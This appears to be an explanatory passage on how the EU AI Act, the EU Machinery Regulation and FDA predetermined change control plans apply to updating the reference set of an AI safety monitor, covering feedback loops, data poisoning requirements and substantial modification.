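If a high-risk AI system continues to learn, *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires its developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. In these loops, biased outputs influence the input for future operations. A monitor that uses its own score to decide which scenes to store could create such a loop. Independent review and a frozen reserve are plausible ways to limit it.

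Where appropriate, the article also requires measures against data poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of the training data set. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, so examples stored only for comparison may not qualify. But the same paragraph also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs or performance, which seems to cover a poisoned reference set.

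These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some biometric systems. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to meet the requirements only after their design changes significantly.

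The delivery robot is probably machinery, which the new regulation removes from the direct scope of Article 15. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The monitor fits the Act's revised definition of a "safety component" because its purpose is to prevent harm to people or property, but meeting that definition alone doesn't make it high-risk.

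Editing a reference set changes how the system performs, so it is a change under the AI Act. The provider needs a new conformity assessment only if the change is a "substantial modification". According to *Recital 128*, this means a change of intended purpose or one that may affect compliance with the Act, such as a new software architecture. Under *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

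A developer could therefore specify from the start which kinds of scene reviewers may add, how far these may lie from the frozen reserve, and which tests each release must pass. The exemption may not cover entries approved by people, because Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE. Replacing the embedding network seems more likely than adding a mat to require a new assessment.

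For the robot itself, the EU's Machinery Regulation separately defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A documented update procedure would therefore help there too.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for approving planned updates, but only for medical devices, so it wouldn't cover an office delivery robot. It could apply to a diagnostic program's built-in monitor that checks whether a patient's scan resembles those the program handles reliably.

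A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission.

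The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that manufacturers include three parts in such a plan: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The testing methods include acceptance criteria fixed in advance.

Editing the monitor's reference set would count as a change to the device, because it can alter which scans the program accepts. The change may require a new submission, depending on its possible effect on safety and effectiveness and on whether an authorised plan covers it. A plan might allow the manufacturer to add reviewed scans from a new scanner model once the updated set passes a fixed hazard test. It would not cover an updated set that failed the test, or scans of a body part the plan doesn't mention.
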